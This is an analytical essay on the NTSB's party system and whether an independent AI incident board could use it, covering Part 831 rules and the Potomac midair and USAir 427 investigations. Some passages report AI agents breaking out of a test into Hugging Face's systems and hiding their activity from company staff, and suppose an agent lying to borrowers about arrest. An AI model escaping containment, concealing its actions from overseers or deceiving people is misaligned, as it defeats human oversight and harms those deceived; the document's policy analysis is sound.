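# The NTSB party system as a model for independent investigation of AI incidents

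## What accident boards do and why AI incidents raise the question

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. It works out why a crash happened and recommends changes that might prevent another, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone. The companies that built or operated the aircraft, ship or train have much of the knowledge the board needs, so the board admits them to its investigations as "parties", an arrangement called the party system. Their engineers help gather the facts, and the board then writes the analysis and conclusions without them.

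In 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered the computer systems of outside companies. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). They want Congress to create such an agency, modeled on the NTSB. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, but it is still only a proposal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

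After an AI incident, the companies that understand the system best also stand to gain or lose from the explanation. Aircraft makers and airlines have been in the same position for decades, which makes transport an attractive comparison.

### Safety investigations and other inquiries

A safety investigation is an inquiry meant to prevent a recurrence. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, drew on practice in aviation, railways and healthcare to design one for robots that work among people. Their process asks three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how to stop it happening again. The "why" is meant broadly. Many investigators use the Swiss cheese model, in which a system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulation. Each layer has weak spots, and an accident happens when they line up. Investigators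 who use this model therefore look for causes beyond the part that broke and the person who last handled it.

In January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit doorway blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. NTSB investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. But the board's probable cause, its formal statement of why an accident happened, goes beyond the missing bolts. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board attributed the blowout to Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing and refitting parts. It also named weak inspection by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, as a contributing factor.

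The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and their purpose is not to settle liability or blame. A lawsuit over the same event would decide who has to pay, and each side would present only the evidence that helped its case. Congress has reinforced this difference with a rule of evidence in the U.S. Code, which bars anyone from using any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in it. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

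The rule has limits. The current definition in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, covers the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. Injured people can still sue, but they have to prove their case without using the board's conclusions, so a company can help the board reach a conclusion without giving plaintiffs one they can use against it in court.

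Prosecutors ask whether somebody committed a crime. The NTSB's investigations take priority over those of every other federal agency, except when a criminal act is suspected. Separating safety investigations from criminal ones matters most to witnesses, who have reason to say little if their words could be used in a criminal trial. Winfield and colleagues cite European aviation rules that allow information from a major accident investigation to be used only for safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims against organisations.

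A regulator's enforcement case is narrower still, because it deals with whether a company broke a rule and what the penalty should be. That leaves out accidents in which everyone followed bad rules. It also puts the regulator in a difficult position when its own inspections contributed to the accident, as the FAA's did in the Alaska Airlines case. The NTSB keeps some distance from enforcement and does not routinely ask other agencies for their enforcement records.

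Most investigations are internal reviews by the organisation involved. Airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of these a year, and Winfield and colleagues note that they take days or weeks, while a national investigation takes months or years. The staff already have the records and know the equipment, but they usually cannot look beyond their own organisation. That limit is tolerable when the problem is a wrongly written maintenance procedure, but it matters much more in an AI incident where one company trained the model and another gave it instructions.

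### The NTSB's independence, size and powers

Congress first assigned aircraft accident investigation to the Department of Commerce in 1926. In 1967, it combined the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and created the NTSB as a nominally independent body within it. The department regulates transport and runs parts of it, so an honest account of an accident may well expose the department's own failings. Congress removed the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency.

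Five members lead the board. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. One seat was empty at the time of the 2025 annual report, and in August the NTSB (2026) announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, was retiring.

A fairly small staff works under the members. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 416 people on September 30, 2025, down from 445 a year earlier, and requests $145 million to run the agency, excluding the cost of moving its headquarters. The staff includes aerospace, electrical and mechanical engineers, chemists, metallurgists and specialists in human performance. Each year they handle more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents and assist with some 450 abroad.

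In 2025 the NTSB completed 1,436 investigation reports, between three and four for every employee, including those who do not investigate. It sent investigators out on 242 domestic cases. The board members adopted only 18 of the reports themselves and delegated the other 1,418 to staff. An agency of this size cannot keep an expert on every engine and signalling system in the country, and in *The Party System* the NTSB gives its small staff as a reason for bringing in outside companies.

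NTSB investigators can issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court, enter accident sites, copy records and question anyone who knows something relevant. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

The board has little power to make changes itself. It may not regulate equipment, staff or operations, or start an enforcement action. In a separate, court-like role, it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties imposed by other agencies. To bring about change, it issues recommendations. It issued 131 in 2025, including 14 urgent ones, and reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed since 1967. That figure is high, but it excludes recommendations that are still open, and the board itself judges whether each one was carried out.

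The response to one accident shows how much the effect of an NTSB recommendation depends on its recipient. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board sent urgent recommendations about the airspace that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. In September 2026, however, the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations on the collision "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Among other things, the FAA had declined to require ADS-B In, a safety system that lets pilots see the positions of nearby aircraft. The board could criticize the FAA publicly but could not order the change.

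An AI board with the same design would depend on someone else to act, and it is not clear who. Common Dreams noted that the United States has no regulator tasked with addressing the threats from advanced AI, so the board might have to write to the companies directly.

### The argument an AI investigator would face

An AI incident usually involves a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which uses it in its own operations or products, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers. Sometimes one company is both. Each run of an agent leaves a transcript, which includes the agent's actions and, if the company keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. Transcripts are the closest equivalent to a flight recorder, but there can be a great many of them. The outside investigators of OpenAI's incident reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts, all very long, according to MINT Research's *Agent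 Risks and Oversight* (2026).

A transcript can show what an AI agent did without showing why. Suppose a lender uses an agent to chase overdue loans, and the agent falsely tells borrowers that they face arrest. One explanation is misalignment, meaning that the model tends to pursue aims, or accept harms, that its developer and users did not intend. If so, the model may lie for other deployers too, and the remedy is for the developer to retrain it and warn its customers. Another explanation is the lender's organisational incentives, meaning the targets, rewards and pressures it sets. Perhaps the lender scored the agent only on money recovered, told it to apply whatever pressure worked, and had nobody checking the calls. A human debt collector might have done the same under those orders, and retraining the model would not remove the cause.

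Both explanations could also be true, if the lender pushed the model and the model complied where a better one would have refused. Many real cases will probably be like this, and the dispute will then be about how much each contributed.

The developer will generally prefer the second explanation. It sells the same model to many customers, and a finding of misalignment affects all of those contracts, whereas a finding about one lender's targets concerns only that lender. The lender has the opposite interest. If the model was at fault, the lender is the victim of a defective product, may have a claim against its supplier, and need not change its targets or its managers, though it would still have to explain why it used such a model with borrowers. A mixed finding lets each of them fix a little and blame the other for the rest.

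The more liability a law places on developers, the more a developer gains financially by showing that the deployer's instructions were to blame. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risk. At a hearing on September 30, US Senator Josh Hawley pitched a law that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

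Developers may also have reasons to blame the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had both trained the models and set up the test, so the breach could be explained by the models' power or by the company's carelessness. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that OpenAI's account favoured the first explanation because it doubled as an advertisement, and that the account drew attention away from the safeguards the company had lowered. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar complaint in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, calling the talk of autonomous models a "convenient framing" that excused the company.

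These are good reasons to distrust OpenAI's choice of words, but they do not establish the cause, because an explanation that flatters a company can still be correct. Klonick was writing in late July, before outside investigators reported, among other findings, that agents had taken steps to hide what they were doing from OpenAI's staff. Poor containment explains how the agents got out but does not so easily explain why they hid their activity. Investigators cannot correct for a company's bias just by knowing its role, because the same developer may want to play down the model's part in one case and play it up in the next.

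### Access, confidentiality, independence and expertise

Whether an outside body could settle such a dispute depends on four things, and they are worth watching in every case.

Access comes first because the evidence in the lender's case is in two places. The developer has the model, the training records and some knowledge of how the model behaves for other customers. The lender has the instructions, the targets and the internal messages in which managers said what they wanted. An investigator who sees only one party's evidence will tend to find the cause there. The NTSB can demand both kinds of evidence in an aviation case, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records until the board releases them. But as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so at OpenAI's discretion.

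Confidentiality rules cover what investigators may keep private and what they may publish. Companies worry about trade secrets and employees about their jobs, but everyone else needs enough of the evidence to judge the findings. As a compromise on trade secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the NTSB to disclose them when a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause depends on it, after giving the company at least ten days' notice. AI incidents raise a further concern, because a full account of how an agent broke into a system may also show others how to do it.

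An investigation board is independent if it chooses its own questions, sets its own timetable and controls the final wording of its reports. When Congress made the NTSB independent in 1974, it was mainly worried about influence from other parts of the government. An AI board would also need to be independent of AI companies, including any whose goodwill it needed for its next investigation.

The need for expertise, however, is a reason to involve the developer. The people who know most about a new model tend to work for the company that trained it, so a board that excluded them might be independent but reach the wrong answer. The NTSB already lists AI among the technologies that have brought "new investigative challenges" to transport, and it wants money to train its staff for them. It relies on the companies' engineers for the knowledge it still lacks, and they work under its direction and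 on its conditions.

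## How the NTSB party system works

The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 illustrates the whole party system well, because many organisations with something to lose took part in the investigation. The NTSB learned of the accident around 9 p.m. on January 29, about twelve minutes after it happened. Its "go-team", the investigators who travel to major accidents, responded the next day. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists thirteen parties, including the airline, the Army, the FAA and the air traffic controllers' union. The board adopted the report on January 27, 2026, by which time the public docket, the file of factual evidence that the NTSB publishes, had more than 19,000 pages.

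The procedure is in Part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 845 covers the board's hearings and reports.

### Who gets in

The NTSB's rules put a career employee, the investigator-in-charge, in command. Under section 831.8, this person manages the fieldwork and supervises everyone doing it, including people from other organisations, until the board adopts a report. A board member usually travels with the team but serves as its public spokesperson, as J. Todd Inman did in Washington.

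The investigator-in-charge names the parties at an organisational meeting near the site. Everyone there signs a roster and states their employer and usual job, which helps the investigator spot people who manage lawsuits or insurance. Those people have to leave, as do reporters and most executives with no technical help to offer.

Section 831.11 sets two conditions for becoming a party. The organisation's employees, functions, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical staff who can actively help. A university laboratory expert in helicopter altimeters would therefore not qualify if it had no connection with the accident. Even an organisation that meets both conditions has no right to a place, because the NTSB picks the parties it needs. Where practicable, the people a party sends should not have been directly involved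 in the accident.

In the Washington collision, the NTSB interpreted "involved" broadly. It admitted PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, and Sikorsky, which made the helicopter, as well as the airport authority and unions for pilots, flight attendants, controllers and machinists. It announced eleven parties on February 10, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, and two equipment companies, Aerosonic and BAE Systems, had joined by the final report. The jet was made in Canada, so Canada's safety board sent a representative under the international aviation treaty. MHI RJ Aviation, the company now responsible for that model of jet, took part as an adviser to the Canadians and not as a party.

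The NTSB chooses the other parties, but the FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation, so that it can carry out its own safety duties. The Coast Guard has the same status in marine cases. In the Washington investigation, the FAA was therefore a party even though its own conduct was in question. It had run the control tower and published the helicopter route chart, and it eventually received 33 of the report's 50 recommendations. Under Section 831.21, the FAA must follow the same restrictions as other parties and share what it learns, and it has no part in determining the probable cause.

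Under sections 831.11 and 845.6, a party's representative may not hold a legal position or also represent claimants or insurers. Claimants are people seeking compensation, such as the relatives of passengers who died. The ban excludes lawyers for both sides of any future lawsuit, the airline's as well as the families'.

Lawyers can take part in an NTSB investigation in limited ways. Under section 831.7, a witness may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, to an interview. The representative can advise the witness but cannot add to the testimony or speak for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove anyone who disrupts the interview. Company lawyers also negotiate with the NTSB's lawyers about publishing trade secrets.

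### What the representatives sign

Each representative signs a short form, the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They agree to follow the NTSB's directions and acknowledge that no party may withhold information relevant to the investigation. They also certify that they are taking part to help a safety investigation and "not for the purposes of preparing for litigation".

That promise covers only the engineer's motive for taking part, which is hard for anyone else to check. The same sentence on the form accepts that facts learned in the investigation may eventually be used in a lawsuit, at the proper time and within the law. An engineer who has spent a week with the wreckage also can't forget it when the company's lawyers start asking questions.

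A second commitment is easier to enforce. Once the investigator-in-charge lifts the restrictions on sharing information, neither the representative nor the company may claim privilege over anything they received through the investigation. Privilege is the legal right to withhold certain material from the other side in a lawsuit. A manufacturer therefore cannot collect an airline's records through the investigation and then claim privilege when the families' lawyers ask for them.

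Representatives of federal agencies do not have to sign, although they have the same duties. An airline association and two pilots' unions objected to this exemption when the NTSB last rewrote Part 831. The NTSB replied in *Investigation Procedures* (2017), its notice announcing and explaining the new rules, that a briefing from the investigator-in-charge was enough.

A party that breaks its commitments can lose its status. Airlines asked for a formal procedure before any removal, and United Airlines wanted a third party, such as a federal judge, to hold a hearing. The NTSB refused. It said that removal was a last resort it had rarely needed, and argued that party status is not a property right that requires a hearing. It has since removed Tesla from one investigation and restricted Boeing's access to information in another.

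### Groups, notes and meetings

The investigator-in-charge divides the work among specialist groups, each led by an NTSB investigator called the group chairman. The Washington investigation had fourteen, including groups for airplane operations, helicopter operations, air traffic control, the wreckage, the flight recorders, and the safety data that various organisations had collected before the accident. A party supplies members only to groups that need its knowledge. It can almost never send an outside consultant, because the NTSB admits companies for what their own staff know about their products and operations.

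On site, each group writes up its evidence in field notes, with photographs and records attached. The members check the notes for accuracy and consider whether the group has looked at enough. All of them must sign the notes before they can leave. A member who still disagrees after the chairman has tried to settle the matter signs anyway and writes the objection on the notes. Each party's coordinator, its main contact with the NTSB, then receives every group's signed notes, including those from groups in which the party had no member.

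Coordinators also attend a progress meeting, usually at the end of each working day. Lawyers, reporters and press officers may not attend. The groups review their findings, and the participants consider what to examine next. They may also discuss whether a danger is serious enough for the NTSB to issue a recommendation before the investigation ends. For example, about six weeks after the Washington collision, the board urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route along the Potomac whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, its opposite end.

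Later, the group chairman turns the notes into a factual report. The members see a draft and can object to it, and any remaining disputes can go to a technical review meeting. But the chairman decides the final text and does not need the members' agreement. The NTSB asks for consensus only at the earlier stage, while everyone has the same evidence in front of them.

Competitors may have to show each other sensitive material, because Section 831.11 allows the NTSB to share one party's confidential information with the others during an investigation, while protecting it as far as possible. An AI developer would probably find this harder to accept than the presence of government investigators, particularly if the deployer also bought models from a rival.

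### What a party may say

Under section 831.13, a party must promptly give the NTSB any investigative information it obtains and may not release that information before the NTSB does. The investigator-in-charge warns parties about this at the organisational meeting. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, a guide for company press offices, gives the rule of thumb that a company may say after an accident what it could have said the day before.

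An operator can tell reporters when it bought the aircraft and when the aircraft had its last major inspection, but it cannot say that the aircraft had no maintenance problem relevant to the accident, because investigators must determine that. A manufacturer can describe what a piece of equipment does in general, but it cannot suggest that the crew acted wrongly or insist that its own equipment did not contribute to the accident.

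These restrictions address the problem of companies competing to explain an event. If one party blames another in public, the second will want to reply, and then neither has much reason to volunteer awkward facts in a group meeting. The NTSB also wants the public to hear about the investigation from one source. The drawback is that for a year or more, outsiders depend heavily on what the NTSB chooses to release. It publishes some material early, and in Washington it gave preliminary information from the flight recorders at a briefing on February 14.

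Section 831.13 allows a party to share information within the company with people who need it to deal with a safety problem, because those who can fix a fault are often not at the accident site. If they plan a change as a result, the party must tell the investigator-in-charge before making it. The party needs the investigator's approval to share information for any other purpose, even within the company, or to send customers a safety warning that draws on the investigation.

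The ban can also cover documents that existed before the accident. When the NTSB proposed new rules in 2014, a law firm asked it to exempt these documents, citing a 2008 letter in which the agency's general counsel had treated them as outside the restrictions. The NTSB declined. It wanted a flexible definition because old training and maintenance records may be central to explaining an accident. This flexibility helps the investigator-in-charge control a complicated case, but makes it harder for a company to know in advance which of its own files it can discuss.

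### Where the parties drop out

The parties help to find the facts. NTSB staff then analyse them and draft the report without the parties, and the board members decide.

The evidence about the controller in Washington shows where one stage ends and the other begins. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter keyed a microphone for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial words. The controller later told interviewers that he felt "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes before the accident, when traffic had peaked at ten aircraft. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had twelve on his frequency. An Army pilot, an FAA manager and a union official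 could all sign notes containing these facts.

The parties to an investigation might not agree on what to conclude from the facts. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, gave Congress the full analysis in her testimony (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The board inferred that the controller had probably begun to feel overwhelmed again in the last two minutes before the collision. He was directing both airplanes and helicopters, which can be separate jobs, and the board concluded that combining them had raised his workload and harmed his performance. It also found that the tower had enough staff for the supervisor to separate the jobs. This finding draws attention to a decision made in an FAA tower rather than to a staff shortage. The FAA and the controllers' union may well have wanted different wording, but neither could vote on the findings.

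A developer and a deployer could do something similar. When the lender's agent threatened borrowers with arrest, for example, the developer and the lender could have signed the same chronology of calls and instructions and still disagreed about why the agent made the false threats.

Fact-finding is not completely separate from analysis. Investigators need some idea of possible causes before they can decide which facts to collect, and the parties' engineers take part in those discussions. An engineer who persuades a group to test one component, or to skip another, may influence the conclusion without helping to write it. The NTSB limits this influence by controlling the groups, the tests and the docket. The crash of USAir Flight 427, for which Boeing and the airline pressed opposing explanations, is a harder test of whether those controls are enough.

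Each party can argue its case in writing under section 831.14, by filing a party submission that proposes findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations. The NTSB tells parties in its guidance to send copies to all the other parties. Because the submissions go into the public docket, anyone can compare what a company asked for with what the board decided, which would not be possible if the company had made its case in a private meeting.

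Parties must file their submissions before the NTSB gives public notice of the board meeting. Airlines wanted to see the draft report before filing, as governments taking part in an investigation do under international aviation rules. The NTSB refused to put this in its regulations but kept the option of sharing a draft when it thought that would help. A party therefore has no right to see the analysis before the board votes on it.

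In a major case, the board may also hold a public hearing to collect sworn evidence. The Washington hearing ran from July 30 to August 1, 2025, and the board heard more than 32 hours of testimony, according to the television station KTVZ. The Army, the FAA and PSA Airlines took part as parties. The NTSB releases the groups' factual reports on the first day of a hearing, so reporters and families can read the evidence months before the board reaches its conclusions.

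The members then discuss and vote on the staff's draft at a public meeting, usually 12 to 18 months after the accident. Parties and families can watch but not address the board. The members can disagree with one another or add their own views. Inman, for example, endorsed the Washington report but warned in a separate statement that equipping the airline fleet with ADS-B In, as the report recommended, would take a long time.

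Taking part did not spare the parties from criticism. The NTSB's announcement of the outcome, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), lists the Army among those whose failures contributed to the accident. The Army and the FAA together received 41 of the 50 recommendations. This is some evidence that parties cannot simply protect themselves, though we cannot tell from it whether the report would have been harsher without them.

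### Powers and protections

The NTSB can compel the parties to produce documents, so it does not have to rely on their goodwill. Its power to issue subpoenas comes from section 1113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, and its powers of entry and inspection come from section 1134. Section 831.9 of its rules lets investigators demand records of any age if they need them, and subpoena medical records and personal electronic devices. These powers also apply to organisations outside the party system, so a company that loses its party status still has to produce its evidence.

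A subpoena is less useful for obtaining an explanation. An investigator can subpoena a million pages of engineering records but may need the company's help to know which ones matter. The party system gives the company's engineers a reason to provide that help without being asked.

Section 1114 governs what the NTSB can publish. It lets the board disclose trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety. This power was a major subject of dispute when the NTSB revised its rules. Boeing wanted to limit it to imminent risks to travellers, but the NTSB kept its broader reading, which allows disclosure when its conclusions or recommendations depend on the secret. In practice, the NTSB's lawyers first try to agree with the company's lawyers on how much to publish. If they fail, the NTSB can publish after giving notice. A company can therefore delay publication and may narrow it, but cannot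 prevent it.

The NTSB gives stronger protection to some safety information that companies provide voluntarily. Many airlines, for example, run programmes in which crews report their own mistakes or analysts study routine flight data for signs of danger. The NTSB withholds such information when it is unrelated to the agency's investigative authority and disclosure might discourage people from providing more. It also removes identifying details from any confidential material it refers to. A group of plaintiffs' lawyers warned that manufacturers could hide evidence by submitting it as voluntary safety information. The NTSB did not tighten the rule in response, but promised separate guidance.

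The law has a separate rule for cockpit recordings. The NTSB never releases the audio to the public, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript when it opens the docket. An appendix to the Washington report, for example, sets the words from the helicopter, the tower and the jet side by side. Pilots can therefore expect that nobody will broadcast their last words, and the public still gets the parts that help explain the accident.

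Witnesses outside the cockpit have less protection. Under an international standard, authorities should release witness statements outside the investigation only if the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Boeing and others urged the NTSB to follow this standard when they commented on the 2014 proposal. The NTSB kept its discretion to publish interview transcripts, including the witness's name, and has formally notified the international aviation organisation that the United States departs from the standard. If an employee admits a mistake to the NTSB, the admission may therefore appear in the docket, where the employer and opposing lawyers can read it.

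### What litigants can use

Section 1154 keeps the NTSB's report, including its conclusions, out of damages suits, but it does not cover the factual reports in the docket. A lawyer for a passenger's family could use evidence of how many aircraft the controller was handling, but not the board's finding that the combined jobs had harmed his performance. The lawyer would need an expert witness to reach that conclusion independently.

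Section 1154 also ordinarily bars litigants from using discovery, the process for obtaining evidence from the other side, to get cockpit audio or the unpublished parts of a transcript. After examining the material privately, a judge can make an exception if a fair trial requires it, and can then restrict who hears or reads it.

This separation helps explain the certification's promise about litigation. A company knows that its opponents in court may later use the facts its engineers help establish, but not the board's conclusions. It therefore has one less reason to dispute the wording of the probable cause with the board, though it still has to consider its reputation and future sales.

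### What changed in 2017

The NTSB proposed the changes in 2014, having last revised Part 831 in 1997. It received 38 comments, and the new rules took effect on July 31, 2017. It had planned to replace "party" with "technical advisor", which would have emphasised that these organisations help and do not negotiate. Many commenters found the new term confusing, so the NTSB kept "party".

The other changes were more practical. This table compares the text in force in 2010 with the rules since 2017.

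| Subject | 2010 text | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the certification | Required of party representatives in aviation cases | Required in other kinds of transport too, except for federal agencies |
| A party's internal review of the accident | No specific rule | The party must tell the investigator-in-charge about it and hand over the findings |
| Sharing information inside a company | Parties could pass on what they needed for a remedy, but colleagues outside the investigation could not receive information without approval | Colleagues who need it to deal with a safety problem may receive it without approval |
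| Proposing findings | Open to any person or organisation involved in the accident | Open only to parties |
| A witness's representatives | No stated limit | One, who may not argue for the employer |

Companies' internal reviews caused the most argument. After an accident, a company will want to examine its own procedures, and could end up running a private investigation alongside the official one. The NTSB first proposed that parties get its approval for any work that overlapped with its investigation. Boeing, GE and the aircraft manufacturer Textron objected that waiting for approval could delay safety improvements, but Textron agreed that the concern about parallel or "rogue" investigations was legitimate.

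Under the compromise in section 831.11, a company can start its own review without approval but cannot keep the review or its findings from the NTSB. If the findings include privileged material, the company must mark it, and the NTSB decides whether it is relevant and whether the public needs to see it. For an AI incident, the disclosure requirement may matter more than any other rule in Part 831. A developer will almost certainly begin its own inquiry within hours, and it has the staff and computing power to finish before an outside board has read the first batch of transcripts.

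Some NTSB documents do not yet reflect the change on internal sharing. In the guidance attached to the 2010 text of the certification, the NTSB tells parties to get approval before informing colleagues outside the investigation. The press guide, which the NTSB revised in August 2024, also quotes the old wording. A cautious company that followed these documents might withhold information that the current regulation allows it to share.

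### What each side gains, and why families have no seat

The party system mainly gives the board knowledge that its small staff lacks. The people who designed, flew and repaired the aircraft can also point out mistakes in the factual record before anyone draws conclusions from them. And because the airline, the manufacturer and the unions have different interests, each has a reason to notice when another leaves something out. This last benefit depends on which parties take part, because their agreement is less reassuring if they all prefer the same explanation.

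The parties gain early access to evidence that may reveal a dangerous fault in their own products. They receive the field notes, take part in the discussions and can argue formally for their version of the cause. They also get some protection from accusations by the other parties during the investigation. The Washington report describes safety measures that the FAA, the Army, PSA Airlines and Sikorsky took after the collision, though some or all of them might have acted even if they had not been parties. In exchange, the parties give up the right to speak freely about the investigation and must let an outside agency examine their internal reviews.

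Victims' families have no place in the party system. The National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, which represents them, asked for one during the 2017 revision. It argued that companies with a strong economic interest in the outcome dominated the party process, and that family representatives could counter the appearance of a conflict of interest and assure other relatives that the investigation was thorough.

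The first of the NTSB's two answers was that family organisations lack the kind of technical expertise its investigations require. This follows from the conditions for party status and is hard to dispute in most cases, since bereaved relatives can rarely help to examine an altimeter. The answer is weaker against a family group that hires a retired accident investigator, but such a group would still fail the other condition, because neither its staff nor its products were involved in the accident.

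The second answer was that there is no conflict of interest, because the investigations are not adversarial, have no legal consequences and leave the analysis to the NTSB. Leaving the analysis to the NTSB reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Under the certification itself, litigants may use facts from the investigation, so a manufacturer has a financial interest in the factual record that its engineers help to compile. The families' lawyers will see the published facts later, but they cannot ask for another test while the NTSB still has the wreckage.

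Admitting claimants would also cause problems, because their lawyers would have a duty to build a case against the companies, and a company engineer might say much less in front of them at a progress meeting. The NTSB instead has a separate division that keeps families informed of the investigation's facts and progress. Families also benefited, at least indirectly, from the 2017 rule on internal reviews. Relatives of people who died in the 2009 crash of Continental Flight 3407 supported it because it would oblige every party to be open with the investigators.

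## USAir Flight 427: manufacturer and airline argue over one crash

On the evening of September 8, 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737 from Chicago, was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather when it flew through the turbulent wake of a Delta jet about four miles ahead. It rolled to the left, dived and hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB adopted its report on March 24, 1999, four and a half years after the crash, ending what was then its longest aviation investigation.

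The impact had shattered the airplane, and its flight data recorder did not record the positions of the rudder pedals or of the rudder itself, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Investigators worked backwards from the airplane's recorded movements and established that the rudder had swung left as far as the air pressure would let it. *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the NTSB's final report, rules out a bomb, a bird strike, a broken rudder cable and the wake by itself. The remaining explanations were that a pilot had pushed the left pedal or that the rudder mechanism had malfunctioned.

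Either answer would hurt one of the parties. A mechanical fault would cast doubt on the Boeing 737, a model with more than 3,000 airplanes in use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*. A pilot's mistake would reflect badly on USAir's crew and training, and on members of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union.

### What the parties asked the board to find

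Boeing proposed that the wake had startled the crew. In its reconstruction, the pilot turned the control wheel to the right to stop the airplane rolling left, then pressed the left rudder pedal when it began to roll back. He eased off for a moment, pressed again and held the pedal down until the airplane hit the ground about 22 seconds later. Boeing explained this by comparing the pilot to drivers who press the accelerator by mistake and push harder because they think it is the brake.

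In the summary reproduced in AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing wrote that there was "no certain proof" against either the airplane or the pilots, and that the evidence was too weak to establish a probable cause. It did not ask the board to name the crew as the cause, but it wrote that a mistaken pedal input was plausible and that the board must consider it seriously.

In its full submission, which the FAA (2022) has put online, Boeing argued that the board could not call a theory the probable cause without "conclusive" evidence. It took the word from the NTSB's report on the 1991 Colorado Springs crash of United Flight 585, another 737 that had rolled over. But the NTSB had used the word to explain why it could not solve that case, and the law requires only a "probable" cause. Because the rudder's position had not been recorded, Boeing's standard would have made almost any finding impossible. An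 unexplained crash was much better for Boeing than one blamed on a defective rudder.

Boeing also listed the evidence for and against each explanation in a table. It gave only one point in favour of each of three possible jams in the rudder mechanism, which was that the jam might fit the airplane's movements. It gave five points in favour of a pilot's input, but acknowledged that the weather was clear, both pilots were experienced and neither had mentioned the rudder.

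USAir, by then renamed US Airways, concentrated on defending the crew. It argued in its submission, *USAir 427* (1997), that flying through a wake was routine. Test pilots who had flown a 737 through the wake of a 727 had recovered easily, and an experienced airline pilot who took part said such encounters were frequent. The airline thought it extremely unlikely that two trained pilots, with the horizon in view, had held the wrong pedal down all the way to the ground.

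USAir also accused Boeing of failing to warn airlines about what investigators came to call the crossover airspeed. Below this speed, turning the control wheel all the way cannot stop the roll that a fully deflected rudder causes. USAir wanted the board to name the failure to warn as a contributing cause.

*USAir 427*, the submission from the pilots' union ALPA, attributes the crash to a jammed valve in the power control unit, the hydraulic device that moves the rudder. It also cites a September 1991 letter in which Boeing told an NTSB official that the control wheel in one 737 model could not counter a full rudder deflection when the flaps were partly extended. If so, the NTSB, like Boeing, had some warning of the problem three years before the crash.

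Two other parties sided with Boeing on the main point. Parker Hannifin, which made the power control unit, noted that the unit from Flight 427 had passed its tests when new, during service and after the accident. The FAA, which had certified the 737, also wanted "conclusive evidence" before the board blamed the rudder. All five submissions therefore favoured the organisation that wrote them, and the FAA had as much reason as Boeing to defend the design.

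### From a jammed valve to a reversed rudder

The 737 had one rudder panel, moved by one main power control unit. A valve inside the unit used two metal slides, one within the other, to direct hydraulic fluid and move the rudder left or right. If one slide stuck, the other was supposed to cancel its effect. Boeing had relied on this design to show that a single jam would not cause a loss of control.

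Investigators first looked for something that could have jammed the valve. In January 1995, at a Boeing laboratory, they put small chips of rubber, aluminium, steel and other materials into a valve and tried to close it. Only a chip of hardened steel jammed it, and that chip left a visible mark. The valve slides from Flight 427 had no such mark, so at this stage Boeing and Parker could reasonably argue that the valve had not jammed.

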